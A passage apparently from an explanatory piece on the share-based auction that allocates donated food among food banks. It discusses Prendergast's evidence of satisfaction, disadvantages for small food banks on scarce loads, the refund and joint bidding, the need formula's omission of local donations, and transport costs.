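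No food bank ever appealed to the fairness committee, which Prendergast also takes as a sign of satisfaction. This is weaker evidence, because a director might not want to ask three colleagues for a larger share of a fixed total. The small food banks needed time to learn, and left many of their shares unspent in the first six months.

The directors were partly right to worry about the best loads. When a truckload is scarce and urgent, as with the baby formula, a food bank with a large account can outbid a small one even if both have the same budget per client. The refund helps only a little, since a food bank with 0.3% of national need would have got back 120 of the 40,000 shares. Joint bidding would have worked better if several small food banks could have agreed on a bid before noon.

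The formula for need also leaves out local donations, so a food bank with generous local donors gets as many shares per client as one with none. The system corrects this only to the extent that well-supplied food banks don't spend their shares. Prendergast has suggested returning some of the shares spent on the most expensive food only to food banks that mostly buy cheap food.

Real money still matters because the winner pays for transport, so a small food bank that can't pay for a truck can't use its shares. Prendergast's 2016 draft concludes that a small food bank can always find food if it has access to a truck.
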